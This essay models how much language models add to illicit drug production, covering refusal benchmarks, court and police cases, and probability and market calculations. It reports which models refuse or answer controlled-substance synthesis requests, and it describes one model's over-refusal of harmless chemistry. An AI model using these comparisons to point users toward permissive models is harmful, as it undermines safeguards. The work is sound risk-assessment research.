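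## Tests of model answers and reports of use by producers

Controlled trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence on language models and illicit drugs comes from cheaper tests in which researchers put a list of questions to a model and score the replies. Police, courts and journalists provide some evidence of how producers have used models. Neither kind of evidence has a control group, which limits what it can show about how much models add to existing sources.

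### How often models refuse

This kind of testing goes back at least to 2023, when Boiko and colleagues published a test of how Coscientist, their AI agent that planned and ran chemistry experiments, handled requests involving dangerous compounds.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, put 512 prompts to four models, all now old, and counted refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent of the prompts, Grok-2 20 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 per cent and an open model from Mistral none.

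These rates cover every prompt, and 14 per cent of the prompts concerned plastic recycling or industrial chemicals rather than controlled substances. Claude's refusal rate for controlled substances alone could be from 69 to 85 per cent, depending on how its refusals were spread across the prompts. Noever and McKee also preferred prompts that posed little practical risk, so even if a model answered all of them, its answers did not necessarily include recipes.

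Newer models vary just as much. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make 282 molecules, ranging from harmless compounds to chemical weapons. Fifty were drugs in Schedules I to IV of American law, with Schedule I the strictest. When the models were set to reason at length, Claude Fable 5 refused every drug in Schedules I to III and about 81 per cent of those in Schedule IV. GPT-5.5 refused more than 90 per cent in every schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 87 per cent in Schedule I and 21 per cent in Schedule IV. One model refused none of the drugs. Muse Spark 1.1 refused all of them, but also about 95 per cent of the harmless molecules.

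Wang and colleagues score models with an index, √(*c* × *q*), where *c* is the share of harmless requests that a model answers and *q* is the share of hazardous ones that it refuses. A model that answers everything or refuses everything therefore scores zero. Muse Spark scores about 23 per cent because it answers so few harmless requests. GPT-5.5 scores about 85 per cent on the main set but 67 per cent on a separate set of 201 designer drugs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as poor generalisation to unfamiliar molecules.

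That is probably only part of the explanation. The fall in the index implies that GPT-5.5's average refusal rate was about 38 per cent lower for designer drugs. Three of the 11 classes in that set, including peptides, are unscheduled enhancement compounds. If GPT-5.5 had answered every request about those three and refused requests about the other eight as often as those in the main set, its refusal rate would have been 27 per cent lower. Much of the drop could therefore reflect a reasonable distinction between controlled and uncontrolled substances.

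Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *ChemGuard-MS*. In June 2026 they questioned 22 models about 100 hazardous compounds and 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in toxicity screening, and labelled the replies by hand. When asked for help making, preparing or acquiring a hazardous compound, the models gave substantive help 74.8 per cent of the time and explicitly refused 22.1 per cent of the time. For the reference compounds, they gave substantive help 90.5 per cent of the time and explicitly refused 6.1 per cent of the time.

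The 74.8 per cent figure is not a rate for drug recipes, because the hazardous compounds were not all drugs, partial help counted, and a reply could be labelled as both a refusal and help. The audit also found that models often mentioned a compound's legal status when asked to identify it, but were then only slightly less likely to help with that compound in a separate request. They helped in 73.2 per cent of cases where they had mentioned its status and 77.8 per cent where they had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

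The two 2026 tests gave conflicting results for at least one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave substantive help in only 10 per cent of Shao and colleagues' requests about hazardous compounds, which would make it one of the stricter models. Wang and colleagues found it considerably more permissive than Claude Opus 5, which refused only about a third of controlled targets. Refusal rates depend on the test as well as the model, and these two tests used different compounds, questions and scoring. Wang and colleagues also left replies that misidentified the molecule out of their refusal rates.

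A 2026 article by de Araujo and colleagues in the *International Journal of Drug Policy* focuses on new psychoactive substances and grades models' vulnerability by severity. According to Shao and colleagues, it reports that models restrict openly illegal requests more strongly than other questions about these substances. Grading by severity improves on counting refusals because it separates vague replies from detailed ones, but even a reply graded as severe may contain only information the reader could have found elsewhere.

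### Why refusals and ratings do not measure uplift

Tests of model answers lack a baseline from existing sources. Noever and McKee looked up three of their questions in public sources and found that government chemical databases contained fuller answers than the models gave, including to questions that some models had refused. A refusal would not have kept this information from anyone able to use those databases. Three examples are too few to generalise from, and models have become far more informative since, but this is the right comparison, and researchers could make it for every question in a test.

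A test that doesn't compare a model's answers with existing sources can rank risks in the wrong order. Models tend to refuse most often for the drugs that the law controls most strictly. But legal schedules are based on a drug's potential for abuse and its medical value, and recipes for a strictly controlled drug may have circulated for decades. Refusing to explain how to make that drug protects less than refusing to explain how to make an obscure drug in a lower schedule, if people want to make the obscure one.

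These tests also involve no real user. An expert grading a reply can fill its gaps without noticing, but novices can get much less out of a model than it could provide, as they did in the computer-based biology trial. A test can also understate the help if it scores only one reply to each request, as Shao and colleagues did, because a determined user can ask follow-up questions.

Nobody attempts the synthesis either. Wang and colleagues warn that the chemistry in the replies they collected is unverified, so a reply that counts as an answer could be useless. Leaving the chemistry unchecked is sensible in a test of safeguards, because a company wants its model to refuse whether or not the answer would have worked. But the test gives the same score to a model that answers everything badly as to one that answers everything well.

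Shao and colleagues did check one kind of answer for accuracy. They asked eight models about the legal status of four listed precursors, and only seven of the 64 replies cited a regulatory framework that matched the official record. Some of the others cited toxicity or the wrong schedule instead. Four chemicals are a small sample, and legal knowledge may be a poor guide to chemical knowledge, but the check revealed mistakes that counting answers would not have revealed.

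Expert ratings are better than refusal counts because an expert can recognise a wrong answer. But the ratings still depend on what the expert assumes about the reader and the other sources available. The chemists who disagreed widely about Claude Mythos 5.1 may have had different ideas of what a textbook already provides.

Refusals reduce what a particular model adds, but they matter much less for language models as a class if an equally capable model will answer. An average refusal rate across 22 models is a poor measure of how much refusals limit the class, because people choose which model to use.

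### How one error can spoil a good answer

Most scoring schemes give partial credit, but a single mistake may ruin a synthesis. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details all being right, and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A grader who marked each detail would give the average answer 95 out of 100, but only about 36 per cent of answers (0.95^20) would be free of errors.

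A user who can go back to the model with problems may do better. If the user notices a share *d* of the errors in time, and the model then corrects them, the chance that the final procedure is right becomes (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))²⁰, where *a* is the accuracy of each detail. The results for some invented values are:

| Accuracy of each detail | No errors noticed | Half noticed and fixed | 80% noticed and fixed |
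|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

In this example, a user who catches 80 per cent of a mediocre model's errors does as well as one who catches none of a much better model's errors. An experienced cook would probably catch more errors than a novice, but would also need less help. A better model helps the novice more because it leaves fewer errors to catch.

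The calculation is too pessimistic about errors. Real procedures tolerate some of them, and mistakes tend to cluster, so more answers would be entirely right than the table shows. But it also assumes that a correction is always right and can be made without any loss of materials, which is too optimistic. If the first sign of an error is a ruined batch, the user has lost the precursors, which may be much harder to replace than the advice.

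Asking the model whether a procedure will work is a cheaper check, but models have not been very good at predicting this. Wang and colleagues gave models the starting materials and conditions of 640 legal reactions from their own laboratory, half of which had succeeded, and asked which had worked. With one exception, a simple statistical model beat every language model on all eight types of reaction. Most of the language models were overoptimistic, though the Claude models were not. Longer reasoning did not help significantly. When the models had to choose which of two catalysts would work in otherwise identical reactions, none did significantly better than chance.

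The comparison was hard for the language models because the statistical model had trained on data from the same laboratory. The reactions were also unpublished, so the language models had to predict the outcomes rather than recall them. They may do much better on a well-documented drug synthesis. Their weakness should matter most when a producer tries something new, such as a designer precursor with no published history. A model that could predict outcomes well would also add most in those cases, so the result is worth checking again as models improve.

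A novice who asks an overoptimistic model for reassurance will often get it. Checking with a second model helps only if the two make different mistakes, and models that learned from much the same literature may make some of the same ones. The value of *d* has to be measured by studying people and models together, which tests of single replies do not do.

### The INCB's statement about AI

Several organisations have said that traffickers already use AI. UN Geneva (2025) reported in March that criminal groups "use artificial intelligence to find alternative chemicals for drug production". The story was about the INCB's annual report, which makes a weaker claim.

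INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025) says that traffickers "will probably find ways" to use AI to identify new structures for precursors. It adds that manufacturers' use of AI will likely limit official efforts to predict which chemicals they might turn to next. The paragraph is in a chapter that forecasts scenarios, and it gives no supporting case, seizure or footnote. INCB's *Report 2024 Press material* (2025) makes the timing clearer by beginning the same sentence with "In the future". UN Geneva's summary states the forecast as present fact.

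In *The New Drug World*, written for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Eligh (2026) says that synthetic drug production benefits from technical knowledge on the internet and from tools like generative AI, but cites no case or source for this. Eligh also warns that people seem to know much less about global drug markets than they think, which is a good reason for caution about this claim too.

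The INCB's forecast is plausible, and some traffickers may have been using AI for this by early 2025. But the spread of uncontrolled chemicals isn't evidence for it, since designer precursors were common long before chatbots.

Officials can use software for the same purpose. Shao and colleagues tested a simple program that compares a molecule's structure and basic properties with those of compounds already under control. Using only earlier records, it flagged 90 of 107 compounds that American authorities later scheduled, but it also flagged about 5 per cent of ordinary compounds. The result may not carry over to precursors, but it suggests that officials can benefit from prediction as well as traffickers can.

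### Documented cases

A report that a drug offender used AI may mean that the person asked a model about production, attempted production after asking, or succeeded because of the answer. Only the last is direct evidence of uplift.

OECD's *Drug Dealers Use AI Chatbot to Enhance Cannabis Production in Birmingham* (2026) reports that police found that two men, since convicted of drug offences, had asked a chatbot for advice on producing stronger cannabis. The case involved growing a plant, not chemical synthesis. The AI-generated summary says that the chatbot "indirectly facilitated" the men's crimes, but does not say whether they followed the advice or whether their cannabis became stronger. They were already dealers, and growers have had books and forums for decades, so the chatbot could easily have added nothing.

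To move this case into the second category, investigators would need evidence that the men changed what they did after the conversation. To show that somebody succeeded because of a model, they would also need a laboratory-tested product, a conversation that supplied something the person lacked, and good reason to think the person would not have got it from anyone else. The evidence would be especially persuasive if a cook had failed repeatedly with the same materials, then asked a model about the problem and succeeded on the next attempt. The model would then be a likely cause, although practice could also explain the success.

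In other recent cases, people supplied the knowledge. In 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against two men over a nearly year-long effort to develop a factory for mass-producing methamphetamine. According to the announcement, police arrested them after a meeting in which they gave detailed instructions for the synthesis and for running machinery they had created. If the allegations are true, the men were providing buyers with chemistry, equipment and training together, and a chatbot could replace only part of that. They could, however, have used one in their own research without anyone knowing.

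### What missing cases can show

No one seems to keep a systematic count of drug cases that involve a language model. The few that reach the news are therefore a poor estimate of how many exist, and interpreting them depends on how likely a real case is to become public.

Police rarely record how a producer learned to make a drug, and prosecutors can prove manufacture without showing how the producer learned. AI companies can see what their own users ask but not what the users do with the answers, and they cannot see how people use models run on their own computers. Courts are also slow, so someone who used a 2026 model may not appear in a published judgment until 2027 or later.

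Investigators are probably becoming more likely to find such evidence, however. Levenson reports for CNN that prosecutors in a Florida murder case quoted a suspect's ChatGPT questions, and that chat records have also served as evidence in an arson case. heise online's *Precedent* reports that American investigators ordered OpenAI to hand over a user's other conversations, name, address and payment data while trying to identify the administrator of a darknet site. Police who seize a cook's phone now have a reason to look for chatbot conversations, although these examples come from serious, well-resourced investigations.

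Suppose that police catch 10 per cent of the producers who succeed because of a model, that they find and record the relevant conversation in 20 per cent of those cases, and that 25 per cent of those records become public. These numbers are invented, but they would mean that one in 200 such producers becomes a public case. With 200 such producers, the expected number of public cases would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37 per cent. Seeing none would be strong evidence only that there were fewer than about 600 such producers.

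If police recorded the conversation in 80 per cent of cases and published 75 per cent of the records, the same absence of published cases would be evidence against there being more than about 50 new producers. The absence is already some evidence against very large numbers of new producers, and it would be much stronger evidence if police searched consistently and reported what they found. It is weaker evidence about large organisations, where one chemist's use of a model could affect tonnes of output without adding a new producer.

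A growing number of cases would not be evidence of uplift either. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more of the people police arrest will have used one, including for questions about drugs. If half of all producers had asked a chatbot about their work and the answers had made no difference, half of the phones seized from producers would still contain an incriminating conversation.

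Police could make the counts more useful by also reporting searches that found nothing. If they searched 200 cooks' devices and found relevant conversations on ten, the other 190 would show how many people managed without a chatbot, or at least without leaving a record of one. Police could also count requests for a recipe separately from conversations about a failed batch, since someone who describes a failed batch has probably tried to make the drug and someone who asks for a recipe may only be curious. AI companies could publish both counts for their own users without revealing any of the chemistry.

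## Calculating counterfactual uplift

Each kind of evidence covers only part of drug production, so an estimate of uplift has to combine several kinds. How an analyst combines them can affect the estimate as much as the evidence itself.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the baseline from historical rates and past cases, then assess what a language model changes. They split the risk into four factors: the number of people who might act, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They developed the method for cyberattacks, but it also suits drug synthesis well if output replaces damage as the fourth factor. The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor.

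### Success as a chain of chances

A producer has to obtain materials, find equipment, have workable instructions, carry out the work and avoid detection until it is finished. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success of cyberattacks and biological attacks by multiplying the chances of passing stages like these. Each chance is conditional on passing the earlier stages, so the product is exact even if the stages are related.

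Suppose a lone novice has a 0.2 chance of obtaining materials, 0.9 of finding equipment, 0.8 of having workable instructions, 0.25 of carrying out the work and 0.5 of avoiding detection (all five numbers are invented). The novice's overall chance is:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent

A language model that only improved the instructions, from 0.8 to 0.95, would raise this to 2.1 per cent. If its advice also raised the chance of carrying out the work from 0.25 to 0.35, it would rise to 3.0 per cent.

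The increase from 1.8 to 3.0 per cent is a relative gain of 66 per cent and an absolute gain of 1.2 percentage points. Out of 1,000 such novices, 30 would succeed instead of 18. Only the absolute gain depends on the links that the language model doesn't affect. If these novices had a 0.8 chance of obtaining materials, the same help would still produce a relative gain of 66 per cent, but the absolute gain would be 4.8 percentage points.

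AI companies sometimes report only the ratio. Anterola and colleagues describe biology trials in which Anthropic looked for a twofold improvement in the scores of written protocols. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, from small samples and without confidence intervals. A ratio of scores isn't a ratio of success rates, and even doubling the success rate adds only 0.1 percentage points for someone who starts at 0.1 per cent.

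The chain also limits how much each kind of help can add. The novice already has workable instructions four times out of five, so perfect instructions would raise the chance of success by at most 25 per cent. Perfect execution would quadruple it. For this novice, whether advice improves practical work therefore matters much more than whether it improves the written procedure.

Some stages can be completed in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of failing such a stage by multiplying the chances that each way fails. Suppose the novice has a 0.6 chance of finding workable written instructions and an independent 0.5 chance of getting them from a friend. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the chance of success is the 0.8 used in the example. A language model that raised the chance of finding written instructions to 0.9 would raise the chance of success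 to 0.95, a relative gain of 19 per cent. For a novice with no such friend, the same help would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, a relative gain of 50 per cent.

All these inputs are uncertain, and their errors compound. Suppose the chances for materials, execution and detection could each be 1.5 times higher or lower than estimated. If the errors are unrelated, the overall chance is uncertain by a factor of about two, so the baseline could be from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent. But errors about materials and detection affect the figures with and without the language model equally, so they cancel out of the ratio. With good trial evidence, an analyst could therefore be fairly sure of the relative gain and still have little idea how many people it applies to.

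Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for ranges and running simulations that draw values from those ranges. To test whether an expert would notice bad inputs, they also gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities, three of which were false and came with false justifications. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of incident data.

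### When the scarcest input sets the limit

The bottleneck calculation instead assumes that the scarcest input determines output. Economists call this a Leontief production function. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms use AI, derives one for production in sequential steps, with manual labour and the labour of managing AI as inputs. If manual labour is the scarcer input, more AI management does not increase output.

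Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small local group has enough precursors for four batches a month, enough equipment for ten and enough skilled time for six, so it makes four. If a language model saved the cook enough time to make nine, the group would still make four because it would have no precursors for more. If the group later got precursors for eight batches, it would make six without the language model and eight with it.

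An analyst can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which calculation they use. Suppose a crackdown halves the supply of precursors and output halves too, while a trial finds that language models make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at practical work. In the bottleneck calculation, precursors now limit output, so the language model adds nothing until supplies recover. In the chain calculation, output is proportional to every link, so the language model still adds 40 per cent to the reduced output.

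This means that the fall in output after a crackdown can't settle which calculation is right. Researchers would need to know whether better cooks make more than worse ones from the same limited supply of precursors. They almost certainly do, because a failed batch uses up precursors and produces nothing. A more realistic formula combines the two calculations:

output = (batches that the scarcest input allows) × (share of batches that work) × (amount from each working batch)

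A cook whose batches fail half the time could double output from the same precursors by eliminating failures, but one who already succeeds 95 per cent of the time could gain only about 5 per cent. The chain therefore better describes a novice hoping for a first success, while the bottleneck calculation better describes an experienced producer who wastes little. A small group could be close to either, depending on its cook.

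Economists have also studied chains of tasks, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits their formal treatment to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when the qualities of tasks multiply together, automating one task changes the value of automating the others, partly because workers move their time to the remaining tasks. If a language model reduced the time a cook spent reading, the cook could spend more time practising, so the model might improve execution without giving any advice about it.

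*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, gives a reason to expect less uplift. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a group may add little or nothing. A beginner who works through several conflicting texts may learn things useful in the lab that they would miss if they asked a model for the answer. Neither paper is about drugs, and trials that measure only the quality of a plan would detect neither effect.

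Both calculations are hard to apply to large organisations, which can pay to get past most obstacles. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative from research on cyberattacks. In that research, Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources, and measure how much AI reduces its cost. If chemical expertise made up 2 per cent of the cost of producing a kilogram (another invented figure), a language model that replaced all of it would cut costs by 2 per cent. This measure would miss problems that an organisation can't solve at any price, but it may be the most informative of the three for routine production.

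### People with materials often have a partner

The chain is exact only if each chance applies to people who have passed the earlier stages. Analysts often have only averages for everyone, and multiplying those can give a badly wrong result. For example, people who can obtain materials often know someone in the trade, and that person may also be a skilled cook. The interviews with cooks suggest this is common.

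Suppose half of all novices have a skilled partner and a 0.4 chance of carrying out the work, while the other half, who have no partner, have a 0.1 chance. The average is 0.25, as in the first example. If a language model raises the chance to 0.3 for novices without a partner and doesn't change it for the rest, the average rises to 0.35, again as in the first example. But if 90 per cent of the novices who obtain materials have a partner, the average among those who obtain materials rises only from 0.37 to 0.39.

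| | Baseline | With a language model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and partners unrelated | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.2 points |
| 90% of those with materials have a partner | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.7 points |

Ignoring the correlation therefore makes the baseline too low and the uplift too high. The uplift in the second row is probably still too high, because the calculation assumes the same improvement in instructions for both groups, and a skilled partner usually knows the procedure already.

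Anterola and colleagues ignore this kind of correlation in their cyber calculation. For biological attacks, they make separate estimates for different skill levels, since a team that passes one difficult stage is more likely to pass the next. Drug estimates could be separated by the three producer types in the same way, although the lone novices would still be a mixed group because only some have contacts in the trade.

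People working without a partner probably gain the most from a language model, but they are also the least likely to have materials. A survey that found large benefits among people who rely on chatbots could therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about production.

### From one person to the whole market

An estimate for the market adds up the producer types. For each type, the increase in supply is:

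*N* × *t* × (*p*₁*q*₁ − *p*₀*q*₀) × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of people or groups, *t* is the share who try, *p* is the chance of success and *q* is the yearly output of a successful producer. Subscript 0 means without a language model, and subscript 1 means with one. The last term, *d*, is the share of the new production that displaces other suppliers' drugs.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar sum over groups with different levels of education. In one scenario with more capable AI, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises about 11-fold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which very few would try. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, argue that greater capability does not automatically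 lead to weapons, because intent is decisive. Intent is much more common in the drug trade, where it depends largely on expected profit and the risk of prison, but most curious people still never try to make a drug.

The following figures are all invented, and the novices' chances come from the first example:

| | Lone novices | Small local groups | Large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 500 | 10 |
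| Share who try | 1% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of success | 1.8% → 3.0% | 60% → 65% | 100% |
| Yearly output of each success | 50 g | 5 kg | 5,000 → 5,050 kg |
| Gain before displacement | 0.6 kg | 100 kg | 500 kg |
| Displacement | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Net gain | 0.3 kg | 20 kg | 50 kg |

Large organisations account for most of the increase, although a language model raises each one's output by only 1 per cent. Their net gain depends mainly on displacement and the change in output. If displacement were 80 per cent instead of 90, their net gain would double. A language model would have to create 2,000 additional successful novices to add as much to supply as that change would, and in this example it creates 12.

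For novices, the share who try could easily matter more than the chance of success. If the prospect of easy advice doubled that share to 2 per cent, 60 novices would succeed with a language model, compared with 18 without one, so the increase would be 42 people instead of 12. None of the controlled trials could detect a rise in attempts, because their organisers recruit people to do the task. A government might care about those 42 people for reasons other than supply, because novices can burn or poison themselves and their neighbours.

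For small groups, uplift depends largely on whether they manage to produce at all. Each percentage point added to their chance of success raises expected output by 20 kilograms, before accounting for displacement. The number of points a language model adds depends heavily on whether the group still has its cook.

### How much new production displaces old

New production lowers the price slightly, so buyers take more and existing suppliers make less. If a 1 per cent fall in price makes buyers take *b* per cent more and existing suppliers make *k* per cent less, the share of new production that displaces existing supply is *k* / (*k* + *b*). This share is high when existing suppliers can easily adjust their output.

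The best figures on buyers come from Goonetilleke, Karpova and colleagues (2025), in *Illegal Drug Use and Government Policy*. They collected listings, prices and reviews from Hydra, a darknet marketplace that handled most retail drug sales in major Russian cities in its later years. The median value of *b* was 3.6, so buyers were very sensitive to price. If *k* were 10 (an invented value), about 74 per cent of new production would be displaced.

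That displacement estimate is probably too low for calculating the rise in total drug use, because some of the extra sales of one drug come from buyers switching from another. If *b* were only 1 for drugs as a whole and *k* were the same, displacement would be 91 per cent.

How much extra supply adds to total drug use also varies by drug. Goonetilleke and colleagues estimate that if amphetamine disappeared, the share of buyers who would switch to a substitute would be twice as large as if the stimulant alpha-PVP did. Extra supply of a drug with close substitutes should therefore add less to total use. Entirely new drugs can add a lot. In their simulations, a family of synthetic stimulants known as bath salts raised total demand by 40 per cent and made up nearly half of all sales. If bath salts made up exactly half, total sales would have risen from 100 to 140, including 70 of bath salts,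 while sales of other drugs fell from 100 to 70. About 43 per cent of bath salt sales (30 of 70) would then have replaced sales of other drugs.

Goonetilleke and colleagues had to infer sales from listings and reviews, and their calculation holds addiction fixed, so it leaves out users who become dependent on a new supply. But it closely predicted how buyers responded when hashish became scarce in 2019, which is a better check than most research on illegal markets has. If their results apply elsewhere, a language model that helped somebody introduce a new class of drug would increase use much more than one that helped somebody make the same weight of an existing drug.

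### Two frameworks from weapons research

Weapons researchers have proposed other ways to organise an estimate. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists five "pathways" by which a language model could help: brainstorming a production process, giving technical assistance with problems, writing code for simulations, designing parts, and sending designs to a manufacturer. These are kinds of help, although Gupta and colleagues describe the framework as covering stages of production. Stewart also asks whether the model does anything new or only repackages what is online, and whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.

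For drugs, the first pathway mainly affects the instructions link. Stewart thinks it adds limited value because the information is probably already in books and on the web. That judgment is reasonable for an experienced reader, but it assumes that a novice can tell good texts from bad ones.

Technical assistance is the most relevant pathway for drug production because it could improve execution. Simulation matters for missiles and reactors but is of little use to an ordinary cook. Part design and manufacture would affect equipment, which small producers can often improvise and large ones can order. None of the five pathways directly supplies precursors. Weighting the pathways equally would therefore overstate the uplift for most drug producers.

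Stewart's assessments of what language models can do are out of date because they were written before the models could produce working engineering designs. Stewart's questions, "Is this new, and can it convey tacit knowledge?", are still a good test of any claimed uplift. The framework doesn't cover whether anyone would try or how much their success would add to supply, so it can help estimate the links in the chain but can't replace the market calculation.

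Stendall, Martin and Sandbrink (2024), writing in *The Nonproliferation Review*, examine how language models might help people reach the "competency threshold" for a chemical attack. In Bajema (2024), *Author Interview*, Stendall argues that language models could help at various stages and that chemical weapons are the "lowest hanging fruit" for malicious actors because they are simpler and more accessible than biological or nuclear weapons.

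Help matters most for people just below the threshold of competence a task requires. Suppose competence follows a bell curve and advice raises everyone's by half a standard deviation. For an easy task, with a threshold one standard deviation below the average, the share of people able to do it rises from 84 to 93 per cent. For a harder task, with a threshold half a standard deviation above the average, the share rises from 31 to 50 per cent. For a very hard task, with a threshold three standard deviations above, it rises from 0.13 to 0.62 per cent. The proportional increase is by far the largest for the hardest task, but the increase in percentage points is largest for the middle one.

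Judging by the interviews with cooks, making small batches of methamphetamine is near the easy end of the difficulty scale and making precursors is near the hard end. If so, a language model would enable relatively few additional people to do either, and the tasks in between would deserve the most attention. Nobody has measured where any drug falls on this scale.

The threshold argument fits a single attack better than a drug business. A drug group needs only one member above the threshold, and it can recruit that person or avoid the hardest task by buying a ready-made precursor. It also has to cross the threshold with every batch. The argument still applies almost unchanged to a lone novice who has materials but no helper.

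### Objections to bottleneck reasoning

The bottleneck calculation is reassuring whenever precursors are scarce, but there are several objections to it. One is that a language model may ease more than one constraint. Alampara and colleagues acknowledge that tight regulation makes some weapons precursors hard to get, but warn against complacency because even small reductions in technical barriers could multiply what malicious people can do.

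The arithmetic supports them if the help is broad. In the first example, making every link 10 per cent stronger would raise the novice's chance by 61 per cent, while perfect instructions alone would raise it by only 25 per cent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) finds similarly broad effects. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of its nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage all contributed.

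This objection applies unusually well to cyberattacks, because nearly every step takes place on a computer. Drug producers need goods and a place to work, so broad improvements are less likely. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) makes a narrower claim, that language models might remove some of the barriers that held back past biological weapons efforts. Anterola and colleagues agree that physical and practical barriers still limit such efforts, but think that laboratory automation and other tools are weakening them. They recommend treating the reassurance as temporary and rechecking it, which also makes sense for drugs.

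Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that language models can describe many of the elements of such success.

The case shows that a determined person can do difficult chemistry without the usual apprenticeship. It doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed, and it happened before chatbots existed. If written sources were enough for him, the baseline for determined people is higher than many assessments assume, which leaves less for a language model to add. Brent and McKelvey's argument is stronger for people who would have given up without someone to answer their questions.

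Another objection is that the baseline changes as people replace search engines with language models. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts worry data limitations and gaps in evaluation make it hard to set credible baselines in biology and to track change over time. The historical data on drugs are better, but the "internet only" baseline is disappearing there too. Search results now include text written by AI, and forums may decline if their members ask chatbots instead.

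OpenAI avoids part of the problem by fixing its baseline at the tools available in 2021, according to Anterola and colleagues. A fixed baseline keeps the total effect of language models visible, but it becomes harder to reconstruct each year. Comparing each new model with those already available is easier, but small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If each of four releases raised a novice's chance of success by 15 per cent over the previous one, every developer could report a modest effect, although the total increase would be about 75 per cent.

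The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares models that scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. On knowledge alone, a new model near the top of that range would add little to the best existing one, even if both were far better than having no model. An estimate of uplift should at least state which of these baselines it uses, and ideally give results for both.

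The last objection is that a few capable users may matter more than the average. If 999 people gain nothing and one chemist at a large organisation solves an important problem, the average gain is tiny but the effect on supply could be large. In the market example, one organisation that raised its output by 20 per cent would add 1,000 kilograms before displacement, twice as much as all ten organisations gained from routine help. A trial with novices would never detect this, and a trial with chemists would detect it only if it included the right problem.

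This objection is strongest for large organisations, because one success there can affect tonnes of drugs. But these organisations also have the best alternatives: they can hire another chemist, buy the solution or keep trying. Without the language model, they would often have solved the problem later. If the model saved an organisation six months, it would account for six months of the extra output, or 500 kilograms, and the organisation would have produced the rest anyway. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how long the problem would have lasted without the model. Past changes in production route suggest anything from a few months to several years.
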